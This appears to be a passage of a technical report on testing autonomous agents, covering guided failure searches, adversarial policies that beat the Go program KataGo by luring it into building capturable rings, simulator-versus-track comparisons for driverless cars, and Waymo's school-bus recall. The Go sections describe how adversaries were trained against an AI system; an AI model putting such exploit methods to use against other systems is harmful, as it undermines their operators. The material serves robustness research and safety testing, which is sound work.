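This assumption also determines what we can conclude from a guided search that finds no falls. If the search normally finds a fall once in 33 episodes, finding none in 100 guided episodes would be about as surprising as finding none in 330,000 random ones. That would be strong evidence against falls of the kind the predictor learned to recognise, but almost no evidence against new kinds.

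In *DREAMTEST*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran situations from the training logs of three simulated agents, using the final version of each agent. The agents parked a car, kept a humanoid upright and drove a small car by camera. In 10,658 humanoid situations, 439 recorded failures became passes and 406 recorded passes became failures. By these counts, more than half of the final agent's roughly 700 failures occurred in situations that the log had recorded as passes. Some of the changes are probably due to chance, since each situation ran only once and outcomes can vary. Predictors trained on the same log were still much better than chance at ranking situations by risk of failure. Old failures therefore seem to indicate which kinds of situation are dangerous, but a recorded pass in a particular situation is weak evidence that a later version will pass there.

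Random testing also fails to tell good agents from bad ones. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid controller saved at different points in training. After random testing, 36 of them had never failed, so a developer relying on those results would have had to pick among the 36 at random. The version chosen using the guided method was more than three times as reliable.

Testers can also use agents' own estimates to choose which situations to test. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested groups of agents that act at the same time and share a reward. Each agent estimates the total reward it expects from the current situation. If one expects 100 and another expects 20, at least one of them is wrong, and their actions may not fit together. Their method, DisQ, runs only the starting situations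 in which the estimates differ by more than a threshold. In most set-ups, across four simulated environments, it exposed more failures than random testing or a genetic algorithm alone. The tester needs access to the agents' internal values, and DisQ compares estimates only at the start of a run, so it misses disagreements that arise later. It would also skip situations in which the agents' estimates agree but are wrong.

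These methods are not yet a standard test for every agent. Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026) note in *Gimitest* that each existing automated method covers only certain environments, training algorithms and kinds of test, and they offer an open-source tool intended to bring the methods together.

### A Go program that had beaten its attacker

In the Go experiments, the tester was an opponent trained specifically to beat KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program at the time. KataGo learned by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and the amount of search before each move is measured in visits. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players when it uses 4,096 visits per move.

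Wang and colleagues trained an adversary, a smaller network, in games against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with weak early versions and moving to stronger ones as the adversary began to win. The adversary could query the network for its response to any position, but had no access to KataGo's weights. The first successful adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's.

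The researchers then patched KataGo with a rule that forbade it to pass while passing could still change the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. By the 3/*n* rule, its chance of winning a game was below 0.3%, with 95% confidence, but this bound applied only to that adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the patched program. It won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search and 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. Training it took 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

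The new adversary lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. The adversary was weak enough at Go that human amateurs could beat it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often dropped only one move before the capture. A tester who used those estimates to look for near-failures would have had almost no warning.

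More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the adversary still won 72% of 50 games against the unpatched program at ten million visits. At that setting, each move takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer.

Amateurs and professionals had played and studied with KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness. After the adversary found the strategy, one of the researchers, an expert player, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo account on a public server.

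KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions that resembled the ring attack. By May 2023, a new version using only 32 visits had won all 50 games against the adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved program. The retrained adversary won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, again by capturing a ring, though in a slightly different way.

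### Nine rounds of attack and defence

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of KataGo after further training on ring positions. A defended version never lost to the original adversary, but retraining the adversary raised its win rate from 0% to 92%. The retraining used 8% as much computing as the defence.

KataGo was again vulnerable to a new attack after its developer added positions from two newer adversaries to its training. Against the May 2024 version, one adversary's win rate fell from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. The other, which had used a trick unrelated to rings, fell from 91% to no wins in 200 games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which won 75% of games at 4,096 visits with a larger, oblong ring.

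Since each defence worked against the attacks it had trained on, Tseng and colleagues tried to keep training the program against new attacks until none were left. In each round they trained the program until its results against the latest adversary stopped improving, then trained the adversary against the improved program. The program played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill. After nine rounds of defence, the program beat all the adversaries it had met, losing only a few per cent of games when it used a reasonable amount of search.

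They then trained a new adversary without access to the program's intermediate versions. It started from an early stage of the original attack, before that attack had discovered rings, and found its own ring strategy. The table shows how often this and other adversaries won, and how much computing their training used compared with the training of the program they attacked.

| Program | Adversary | Visits per move by the program | Games the adversary won | Adversary's share of computing |
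|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2024 | retrained | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | retrained | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | fresh | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| After nine rounds | fresh | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| After nine rounds | ninth-round | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | ninth-round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |

The ninth-round adversary was the last of the series, and the program never trained against it. It won 59% of games when the program searched with 4,096 visits, while the fresh adversary won 4% at the same setting. The lower figure reflected a weakness of the fresh adversary, so it does not show that the defence nearly works once the program searches enough.

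The adversaries of rounds five, six and eight had also done badly against the programs they attacked. Tseng and colleagues doubt that those programs were more robust than the final one, because the ninth-round adversary could beat them all. They think it more likely that the weaker adversaries' training had stalled. Slow progress is also not a reliable reason to stop an attack. The original ring adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day) before it abruptly found the strategy that worked.

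Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days and training the defences took 282, so finding weaknesses took about 18 times as much computing as repairing them. A developer on a fixed budget could therefore easily run out of money for attacks with many weaknesses still undiscovered.

The program did not generalise across ring attacks as a human would. To a human player, they are all the same trick, and someone who can beat one can almost certainly beat the others. Tseng and colleagues tested whether the type of neural network caused this by training a Go program that used a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's, which builds up from local patterns. A retrained adversary beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. They also cite a 2024 study in which Wu and colleagues tested a hybrid of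 the two network types on a set of ring positions and found it more robust than a similar convolutional network but still vulnerable. Those positions came from the existing attack, so the result does not show how the hybrid would do against an adversary trained to beat it.

Language models show a similar pattern, in that defences which stop a fixed collection of attacks have often failed once attackers adapted to them.

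### Training on the failures a test has found

Developers of driving systems and robots also repair the failures they find, often by retraining the policy on them. If the repaired policy then passes the same tests, the developer knows that it handles those situations, but the policy may have learned little about similar ones.

Uesato and colleagues measured how much replaying old failures can miss. They reran the situations in which the agent had failed during training, most recent first, and switched to random testing if none of them caused a failure. For the median humanoid controller, this found a failure after about 10,000 episodes, eleven times faster than random testing alone. One of the five controllers passed every replayed situation but could still fall from other poses. For the driving agents, the test distribution could produce fewer than 20 of the recorded tracks. The final agents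 passed all of those, but the median agent still crashed on about one new track in 1,000.

Replay can also make a search method look better than it is. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, each method proposed 50 situations, which the researchers ran in the simulator. Some methods used a genetic algorithm that started with failures from the training log and altered them. For the camera-driven car, one such search produced an average of 36.8 failures in 50 runs, but 33.0 were exact copies of failures in the log. Only 3.8 were new, nearly all of one behavioural type.

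The search used Xu and colleagues' own failure predictor, DreamTest. It trains a world model, a network that predicts step by step what the agent will observe and do, and uses it to predict several complete runs from each proposed situation. Each situation's score depends on how many of the predicted runs end in failure and how confidently the model predicts failure. When the researchers used DreamTest to rank 3,000 freshly drawn situations and ran the top 50, they found an average of 12.2 new failures, of several behavioural types. The genetic algorithm found more failures in total but less than a third as many new ones.

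Xu and colleagues suggest that the predictor identified the dangerous region around a known failure so accurately that the genetic algorithm kept searching there. They recommend counting only new failures and checking whether these differ in behaviour, because otherwise a tiny change to a known failure would count as a new one. By that count, the best search with DreamTest found between 12 and 22 new failures in 50 runs, depending on the agent. Random testing of the parking agent found an average of 0.5, so the agent would have passed many random tests of that length.

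A developer can reduce the problem by keeping some failures out of training and using them to test the repaired policy. These failures have to differ in kind from the ones used in training. If a search produces 100 variations of one cut-in crash and the developer trains on 80, passing the other 20 shows only that the policy has learned to avoid that crash. The new adversary in the Go study was a more demanding test because it could search for failures that no earlier test had found.

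Repairs can also make ordinary performance worse. Tseng and colleagues put a version of KataGo through nine rounds of defensive training, then matched the result against the version they had started from. The original won 66% of the games, with both using 4,096 visits. A policy retrained to survive adversarial tests therefore needs to repeat the ordinary tests too.

### How far the results apply to cars and robots

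A Go program plays against an opponent who gains from its failure, which a driverless car rarely faces in ordinary traffic. The Go adversaries played enormous numbers of training games, could query the program's network freely and spent many moves setting a trap. An 81% win rate for such an adversary therefore can't be used to estimate how often a driverless car would crash. KataGo's years of public use suggest that an agent can have a severe weakness that ordinary conditions rarely expose.

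That protection depends on nobody knowing about the weakness. After Wang and colleagues published the ring attack, other people used it against several leading Go programs. Something similar could happen on the road without anyone wanting a crash. If drivers learned that a certain way of edging forward always made a driverless car give way, they might do it every day. A situation that had been rare in the operational distribution would then become common, and so would the failures that occur in it.

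Uesato and colleagues' results apply more directly, because their agents failed without an opponent. The humanoid fell from starting poses within its normal range, but so rarely that thousands of random tests would usually have missed the failures. A driving policy with a comparable failure probability per trip would fail about nine times in a million trips. These numbers can't be applied directly to deployed systems, because they come from 2018 research agents in simple simulators, without the separate safety subsystems that many driverless cars have.

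The choice of agents also limits the conclusion. Researchers tend to study agents that they can run cheaply and query without restriction, and a successful attack makes a more interesting paper than a failed one. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, but they accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues argue that robustness should be easier to achieve in Go than in most settings because the rules allow only a limited set of moves, the programs are far better than people, and playing safely does not conflict with playing well. If Go programs cannot be made robust, they expect robustness to be even harder to achieve in open-ended applications.

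They argue convincingly that removing every failure is difficult, but less convincingly about how often the remaining failures would matter. An autonomous car can slow down when its confidence is low, and its developer can restrict it to certain roads and weather. KataGo had to keep playing whatever its opponent did, and it usually rated its chances of winning highly until it was too late to recover.

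The result most likely to carry over to driving systems is that repairing one weakness did not protect an agent against variants of it. Li and colleagues found that driving systems also treat similar situations inconsistently, with autopilots passing a harder test and failing an easier one. A developer who has retrained a policy on a set of cut-in crashes should therefore run a new search against the retrained policy, with at least the original budget, to check whether it still crashes in cut-ins that differ from the repaired ones.

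## Comparisons of simulated tests with physical ones

Nearly all the driving and robot tests described so far ran in simulators. The difference between how a system behaves in a simulator and in the physical world is called the simulation-to-reality gap. False passes, tests that the system passes in simulation but would fail physically, are the main concern for anyone relying on a clean test record. To count them, researchers have to run the same scenarios in both settings.

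### A pedestrian crossing in simulation and on a track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) compared simulated and physical tests of a Lincoln saloon running version 3.5 of the driving system Apollo. They scanned part of a test facility in California and built a copy of it in the simulator LGSVL. In their scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian steps into the road, hesitates and walks on. They counted a run as unsafe if the car's centre came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian's centre.

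Fremont and colleagues varied when a simulated pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating and how long the hesitation lasted. About 2% of the 1,294 simulated cases were unsafe. They picked seven cases by hand (two unsafe, three marginally safe and two comfortably safe) and repeated them in 23 runs on a track, where a motor pulled a dummy across the road.

| | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
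|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in simulation | 5 | 3 |
| Safe in simulation | 1 | 14 |

The simulation and track results agreed in 19 of the 23 runs, or 83%. Of the 15 runs predicted to be safe, one was unsafe on the track, a false-pass rate of 7%. With so few runs, the true rate could be as high as 28% at 95% confidence, even if the runs were independent. The false pass came from a marginal case in which the car kept 5.85 metres away in simulation but came within 1.94 metres on the track. The comfortably safe cases produced no false passes, but in one run the distance fell to 2.79 metres on the track, compared with 5.45 metres in simulation.

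Simulated and track results can disagree even when the simulator is not wrong. One case that was unsafe in simulation led to two unsafe runs and two safe ones on the track, so no single simulated verdict could have matched all four. Some of this variation came from the track test itself, because someone had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. Comparing the share of unsafe runs in simulation with the share on the track would be fairer, but that takes many runs of each case.

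### Why overall agreement misleads

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 scenarios both ways, and 25 of them end in a physical failure.

| | Fails physically | Passes physically |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | 5 | 5 |
| Passes in simulation | 20 | 970 |

Suppose a simulator matches the physical test results in 97.5% of 1,000 scenarios but misses 20 of the 25 physical failures. Predicting a pass for every scenario would give the same agreement. A second simulator catches 24 of the failures but also predicts failure in 100 scenarios that pass physically. Its agreement is lower, at 89.9%, but one of its 876 predicted passes is false, compared with 20 of 990 for the first. The second simulator's false alarms take up the developer's time, but a false pass is more serious because it can put a dangerous fault on the road.

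Even a low false-pass rate can produce many false passes when most simulated runs are passes. If the rates from the track had applied to all 1,294 cases in Fremont and colleagues' study, about 16 of the simulated failures and about 85 of the simulated passes would have been unsafe on the track. But the track cases were hand-picked, so they cannot give the rate for the whole set. The estimate of 85 is probably much too high, because the only false pass came from a case that the researchers had chosen for being close to failure.

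Few studies measure false passes well, partly because physical tests are slow. Fremont and colleagues needed eight people for half a day to set up the scenario, and another half-day for about 25 runs. Testers with limited track time also have good reason to spend it confirming failures found in simulation, but those runs don't show how often the car fails on the track after passing in simulation. To measure that, testers would have to spend most of their track time on scenarios the car passed in simulation, preferably chosen at random.

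### Where the differences come from

Camera images are one source of error in simulated tests. *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) compared a toy-sized car on an 11-metre track with a simulated copy of both. Three types of neural network steered the cars, and the researchers distorted the camera images in 19 ways, such as blur, fog and changes in brightness, at five strengths. Of 86 tests that passed in simulation, 25 failed on the physical track, a false-pass rate of 29%.

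The gap between simulated and physical results depended on the kind of distortion. When Stocco and colleagues changed brightness, contrast or colour saturation, the cars passed 18 of 45 tests in simulation but 7 of 45 on the track. When they reduced image quality, for example by compression, the physical cars did slightly better than the simulated ones. The physical cars also did better against adversarial images, which contain a pattern calculated to make the network steer the wrong way. They passed 14 of 36 tests, compared with 4 of 36 in simulation, perhaps because noise in real images disrupts the pattern.

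Stocco and colleagues trained separate networks for the simulated and physical cars, so some of the gap in these figures may come from differences between the networks rather than from the simulator's errors. A developer can avoid this problem by testing the same network in both settings.

Vehicle dynamics are another source of differences between simulated and physical tests. The simulated car in Fremont and colleagues' study turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not accurately model driving slightly uphill. In Stocco and colleagues' study, the steering commands in normal driving were statistically indistinguishable between the simulated and physical cars, but the cars' paths differed, and the physical cars drove less smoothly. A tester who compared only the steering commands would have concluded that the simulator was accurate.

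Timing errors arise when the driving system receives information or acts on it sooner or later than it would in the vehicle. Apollo ran on different computers in the car and in the simulation. The toy car's motors took time to respond to commands, but its simulator didn't include this delay. At 20 metres per second, a car travels two metres during a delay of a tenth of a second, which is enough to turn a near miss into a collision.

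A track test reveals little about errors in how the simulator models other road users. The dummy followed the same straight line as the simulated pedestrian, and neither could react to the car. A real pedestrian might step back or start running. Close agreement between simulator and track would therefore not show whether people behave as the scenario assumes. Testers have to check that against recordings of real traffic.

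Better simulator graphics might not have prevented the false pass on the track. Fremont and colleagues replayed the six unsafe track runs and attributed one, the only collision, to Apollo failing to detect the pedestrian, and another to it wrongly predicting where the pedestrian would go. In the other four, including the false pass, Apollo's planning software alternated between yielding and trying to go first.

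### Repeated runs with different verdicts

A simulated test can also pass on some runs and fail on others with identical inputs. Software engineers call such a test flaky. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and programs that run at the same time as possible causes. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) found that flaky tests were common in two widely used open-source driving simulators.

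Estimates of how common flaky tests are vary widely. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of tests were flaky, depending on the definition of failure. *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn, 2025) found that one-third of driving scenarios run in CARLA are potentially flaky, according to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026).

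If a scenario ends in a crash 10% of the time, a single run has a 90% chance of passing. A tester would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash. The scenarios in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025), which also used CARLA, averaged about 13 minutes each. At that speed, 29 runs of one scenario would take more than six hours. An adversarial search that runs each scenario only once may discard a dangerous one after a lucky pass and search elsewhere.

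The right response to the variation depends on its source. If the simulator causes it, for instance because the computer is overloaded, the tester should remove the cause. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) measured how much the positions of cars and pedestrians in CARLA varied across repeated runs. The variation stayed within acceptable limits only when the computer was at 75% of its capacity or less and each run stopped at the first collision.

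If the driving system causes the variation between repeated runs, a deployed car may vary in the same way, so the tester needs to keep the failures. Fremont and colleagues ran the same simulation five times and got noticeably different trajectories. They attributed this to Apollo or its connection to the simulator, LGSVL, because LGSVL is deterministic. The 2022 study discarded flaky tests from its dataset. That makes results easier to reproduce, but it could also remove the scenarios in which a car is close to failing. It is safer to rerun passes in the most dangerous scenarios and report how many repeats failed.

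### Running the same test in two simulators

Checking results in a second simulator costs less than checking them on a track. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) tested a system that warns drivers about pedestrians in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. A run was unsafe if the system had not detected the pedestrian and the car hit or nearly hit them. The researchers used a genetic algorithm to produce 400 dangerous scenarios in each simulator, then ran each set in the other one.

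| Where the search ran | Safe there | Of these, unsafe in the other simulator | Unsafe there | Of these, safe in the other simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 171 | 38 | 229 | 151 |
| Pro-SiVIC | 164 | 0 | 236 | 24 |

The two simulators gave the same verdict on 53% of the scenarios from PreScan and 94% of those from Pro-SiVIC. The choice of scenarios can therefore make the same pair of simulators appear unreliable or nearly interchangeable. The searches supported only one common conclusion about the system's weaknesses, that it tended to fail when the car was travelling at 72 km/h or more.

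About a fifth of Pro-SiVIC's messages never reached the warning system because the software receiving them was too slow. Borg and colleagues ran each Pro-SiVIC scenario 20 times and used the most frequent measurements. This works well for occasional lost messages, but it would also count a driving system that fails in three runs out of 20 as passing.

Sorokin and colleagues' 2026 comparison shows that the problem persists with newer tools. Besides Autoware Mini, they tested FrenetiX, a program that plans a car's path, in a simple simulator and a detailed one. The two simulators gave the same verdict in 62.3% of scenarios. They also trained a classifier to predict when the verdicts would match, so that their search could save computation by using the simple simulator. When they later reran a sample of the simple simulator's passes in the detailed one, 16% failed for FrenetiX, and 20% failed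 for Autoware Mini in a scenario where a pedestrian crosses the road. The scenarios came from a search for dangerous situations, so these rates would probably be lower in ordinary traffic.

Some researchers combine the verdicts of several simulators. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) used two general-purpose simulators to predict when a lane-keeping system would fail in a third, which modelled a specific vehicle. Together they predicted its failures better than either did alone. Such methods rest on the idea that a verdict is probably more reliable when two simulators agree on it, as *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) explains. But simulators can share an error. If neither models glare, both will pass a car whose camera fails in low sun.

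### Learned video models as test environments

Engineers build a conventional simulator from equations and hand-made objects, whereas a world model, like the one in DreamTest, learns from recordings to make its predictions. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) adapted Veo 2, Google's video generator, to a two-armed robot. The model generates the next images from the current images from four cameras and the robot's planned movements. The policy uses these images to choose its next movements, and the cycle repeats for eight seconds.

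Researchers at Google DeepMind compared eight versions of a robot policy on five tasks, such as putting a snack bar into the pocket of a lunch bag. They ran the same 80 combinations of scene and instruction in a video model and on physical robots, and people judged each run a success or a failure. The video model ranked the policies accurately. Its predicted success rates had a strong linear correlation with the real ones but were lower.

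They also edited the scenes to include unfamiliar backgrounds, distracting toys or new objects to pick up, then recreated those scenes physically. For their best policy, the model correctly predicted that new objects would lower the success rate most and distracting toys least. The correlation between predicted and real success rates across the four kinds of change was 0.86, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The comparison used more than 1,600 physical trials in total, far more than Fremont and colleagues' 23 track runs.

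Simulated and physical tests can agree on average but disagree about which scenes a policy fails. Suppose a policy succeeds in 56 of 80 scenes on the robot and 40 of 80 in the video model. The model's lower success rate makes it look conservative, but its 40 passes could include anywhere from none to all 24 of the scenes in which the robot fails. A correlation between success rates cannot distinguish these cases, which requires comparing the results scene by scene.

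Checking whether the model predicts rare failures is even harder. If a policy did something dangerous once in 1,000 attempts, 1,600 physical trials would contain one or two examples on average, which is far too few. The trials also measured whether the robot completed its task, and a robot can complete its task while endangering someone.

In a separate test, Choromanski and colleagues looked for dangerous behaviour by adding hazards to the images. In one generated video, the robot reached for a block and touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop while scissors lay on the keyboard. The researchers staged both scenes with props, and the physical robot behaved in the same unsafe way. These results confirm that the model can reveal real failures. To estimate its false-pass rate, the researchers would also have to stage a sample of scenes in which the robot behaved safely in the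 generated video.

The model has difficulty with contact between objects, especially small ones, and in one video an object appeared from nowhere. Such an error could cause a false failure, or a false pass if a hazard vanished. Choromanski and colleagues mention GAIA-3, a model from the driving company Wayve, as similar work for cars. An eight-second test of a robot at a table is weak evidence of how well such a model would predict collisions in traffic.

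### Validating a simulator for a stated use

A simulator may be accurate enough to compare two braking systems on a dry road but not to test pedestrian detection at night. To validate it, the tester has to state the intended use, the conditions and the largest acceptable error, then compare simulated and physical runs under those conditions. The physical runs should not include any that engineers used to tune the simulator, since it will match those better than others.

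The tester also has to separate the simulator's errors from mistakes in carrying out the physical test. Fremont and colleagues recorded what the dummy and car did on the track, then simulated those events again. They compared the trajectories using the Skorokhod metric, which measures the largest deviation in position or timing, counting one metre or one second as 1. The track and simulated trajectories of the car were 5 to 11 units apart on average, while repeated simulations were 1 to 4 apart.

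If testers knew the largest possible deviation between simulation and reality, they could require a bigger safety margin in simulation. With position errors of at most one metre, for example, a simulated gap of four metres would guarantee at least three in reality. Fremont and colleagues concluded that their simulator was not yet accurate enough to support such guarantees. In the run that produced the false pass, the distance to the pedestrian was 3.9 metres less than in the original simulation, a difference larger than the simulated margin of 3.35 metres.

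Another approach is to estimate the false-pass rate directly. Let *s* be the share of trips that fail in simulation, *a* the share of those that would also fail physically, and *r* the false-pass rate. The physical failure probability is then

*sa* + (1 − *s*)*r*

If simulated failures are extremely rare, *s* is close to zero and the result is close to *r*. To show that a car fails on fewer than one trip in a million, a tester therefore has to show that *r* is below one in a million. By the 3/*n* rule, that takes about 3 million paired trips without a false pass. Establishing the failure probability without a simulator would take just as many physical trips. At 50 track runs a day, 3 million trips would take 164 years.

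Simulation reduces the need for physical testing only if the tester can apply validation results from common or staged situations to rare ones. Suppose a dangerous kind of crossing occurs on one trip in 10,000. If a tester stages 300 randomly drawn examples of it and finds no false passes, the tester can bound the false-pass rate for such crossings at 1%. They would then add at most one undetected failure per million trips. At Fremont and colleagues' pace, the 300 runs would take about six days after setup.

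Comparing simulated tests with physical ones works only for situations that somebody has thought to stage, and the staged versions have to resemble those that occur in service. Testers may also be unable to safely reproduce the most severe cases, such as a child running out in front of a fast car. They can use a dummy, but then they need evidence that the car's sensors respond to it as they would to a child.

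Testers can choose physical runs more efficiently by using the policy's uncertainty. Stocco and colleagues estimated each network's uncertainty by measuring how much its steering varied when they randomly switched off some of its neurons. The half of the simulated passes with the greatest uncertainty contained 21 of the 25 tests that failed on the track. A developer using this rule would have skipped the other 44 tests, of which four (9%) failed. Developers who select physical tests this way should also run a random sample of the rest to estimate how many false passes the rule misses.

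## The record of driverless cars in service

A driverless taxi in service meets situations as often as they occur in its city, including ones that nobody tested on a track or in a simulator. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has the most closely studied record. Its cars have had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but they kept committing one dangerous traffic offence after a software fix had passed the company's own validation.

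### Waymo cars and stopped school buses

All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a folding stop sign on its side, is out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached such a bus from a side street. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side while children were getting off. A television station broadcast video of the incident, and on 17 October the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) notes that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week and concludes that similar incidents had probably happened before.

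Atlanta's school district had counted six cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). After hearing about Atlanta, the district in Austin, Texas, checked the footage from its own bus cameras. By 20 November it had listed 19 violations since the school year began in August. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. A district spokesman said in CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) that Waymo had refused the district's request to stop driving at the times when children get on and off buses.

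On 10 December Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles because a car yielding to a school bus sometimes moved off while the bus's stop arm was still out. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (Waymo, 2025) attributes the fault to a combination of old and new software. The cars already had features that kept them from holding up priority vehicles, such as buses. A release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, a yielding car sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the school bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off.

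A test of whether the car stops for a school bus could easily miss this fault, because the software would pass if the simulation ended when the car stopped. To catch the fault, testers would have had to keep the simulation running until the bus folded in its stop arm, and to include whatever led the software to calculate that the car was blocking the road. Waymo's recall report does not list the tests that the August release had passed, so outsiders cannot tell whether its testers left this situation out or ran it without seeing the fault.

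Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October while investigating a rise in such incidents. On 30 October a company safety committee decided to issue a fix before the next scheduled release. After what Waymo calls "successful validation", it installed the fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritizes clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions. Mauricio Peña, its chief safety officer, said in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses* (2025) that the company believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses.

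### Incidents after the remedy

The Austin district had recorded 20 violations by 1 December, two weeks after Waymo finished installing the fix. By mid-January 2026 the district had counted 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, described one of these incidents in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up children. The car sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

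The November fix stopped a car from moving off to get out of the bus's way. In this case the car waited for help, and a remote human agent gave it the wrong answer. Testers could not have produced this failure by simulating only the driving software, because that would have left out the agent.

Some of the earlier incidents may also have had other causes. Atlanta's count starts in May, three months before the release that Waymo blamed. Waymo had said that the car in the September video could not see the bus's lights or stop sign, according to *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in autonomous vehicle safety, asked in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* whether the behaviour had been there all along without Waymo noticing or acting on it. If several faults cause the same offence, fixing one does not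 fix the others.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether Waymo's recall remedy was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed it. NHTSA wrote that most of the incidents identified in the earlier investigation happened after Waymo completed the remedy on 17 November 2025, but it has not concluded that the remedy failed. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

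The cars may have failed less often after the remedy even though most of the incidents came after it, because that period was probably much longer. Suppose investigators counted 25 incidents in the three months before the remedy and 35 in the nine school months after it. The monthly rate would have fallen by more than half. Calculating the real change requires knowing how often the cars met stopped school buses in each period. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA demanded the number of such encounters for every vehicle. The agency has kept even the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

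The earlier rate provides a rough check on Waymo's statement about citations. In Austin, its cars received 20 citations in about 15 weeks of school, or 1.3 a week. Roughly 20 school weeks passed between the end of March and early November 2026, so at the old rate the cars would have received about 27 more. If they really received none, the 3/*n* rule puts the new rate below 0.15 a week, about a ninth of the old one. This assumes that the cars encountered as many buses as before and that the district was as likely to catch and cite violations. Citations also miss some incidents, including the earliest one that Waymo linked to the fault, on 22 September 2025.

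### The fleet's crash record

Waymo's crash figures are much more favourable. In December 2025 the company claimed that its cars had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same cities, and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. NPR added that independent analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI supported the claim that the cars are safer.

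The most detailed peer-reviewed comparison is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo. They compared the fleet's crashes per driverless mile with the rate of police-reported human crashes in the areas where it operates. People don't report every minor crash to the police, so they raised the human rate for injury crashes. They also gave more weight to human crashes in the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.

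A fair comparison also has to count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose human drivers cover 100 million miles and have ten collisions, each between two cars, so 20 cars crash. Waymo's figures include every crash that involves one of its cars, whoever caused it, so the comparable human rate is 20 crashed cars per 100 million miles. Using ten would make Waymo look twice as bad relative to human drivers.

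The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo had 96% fewer of these with reported injuries than the human benchmark (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), and 91% fewer that set off an airbag (76% to 98%). The intervals account for chance variation in the number of crashes, but not for errors in the benchmark.

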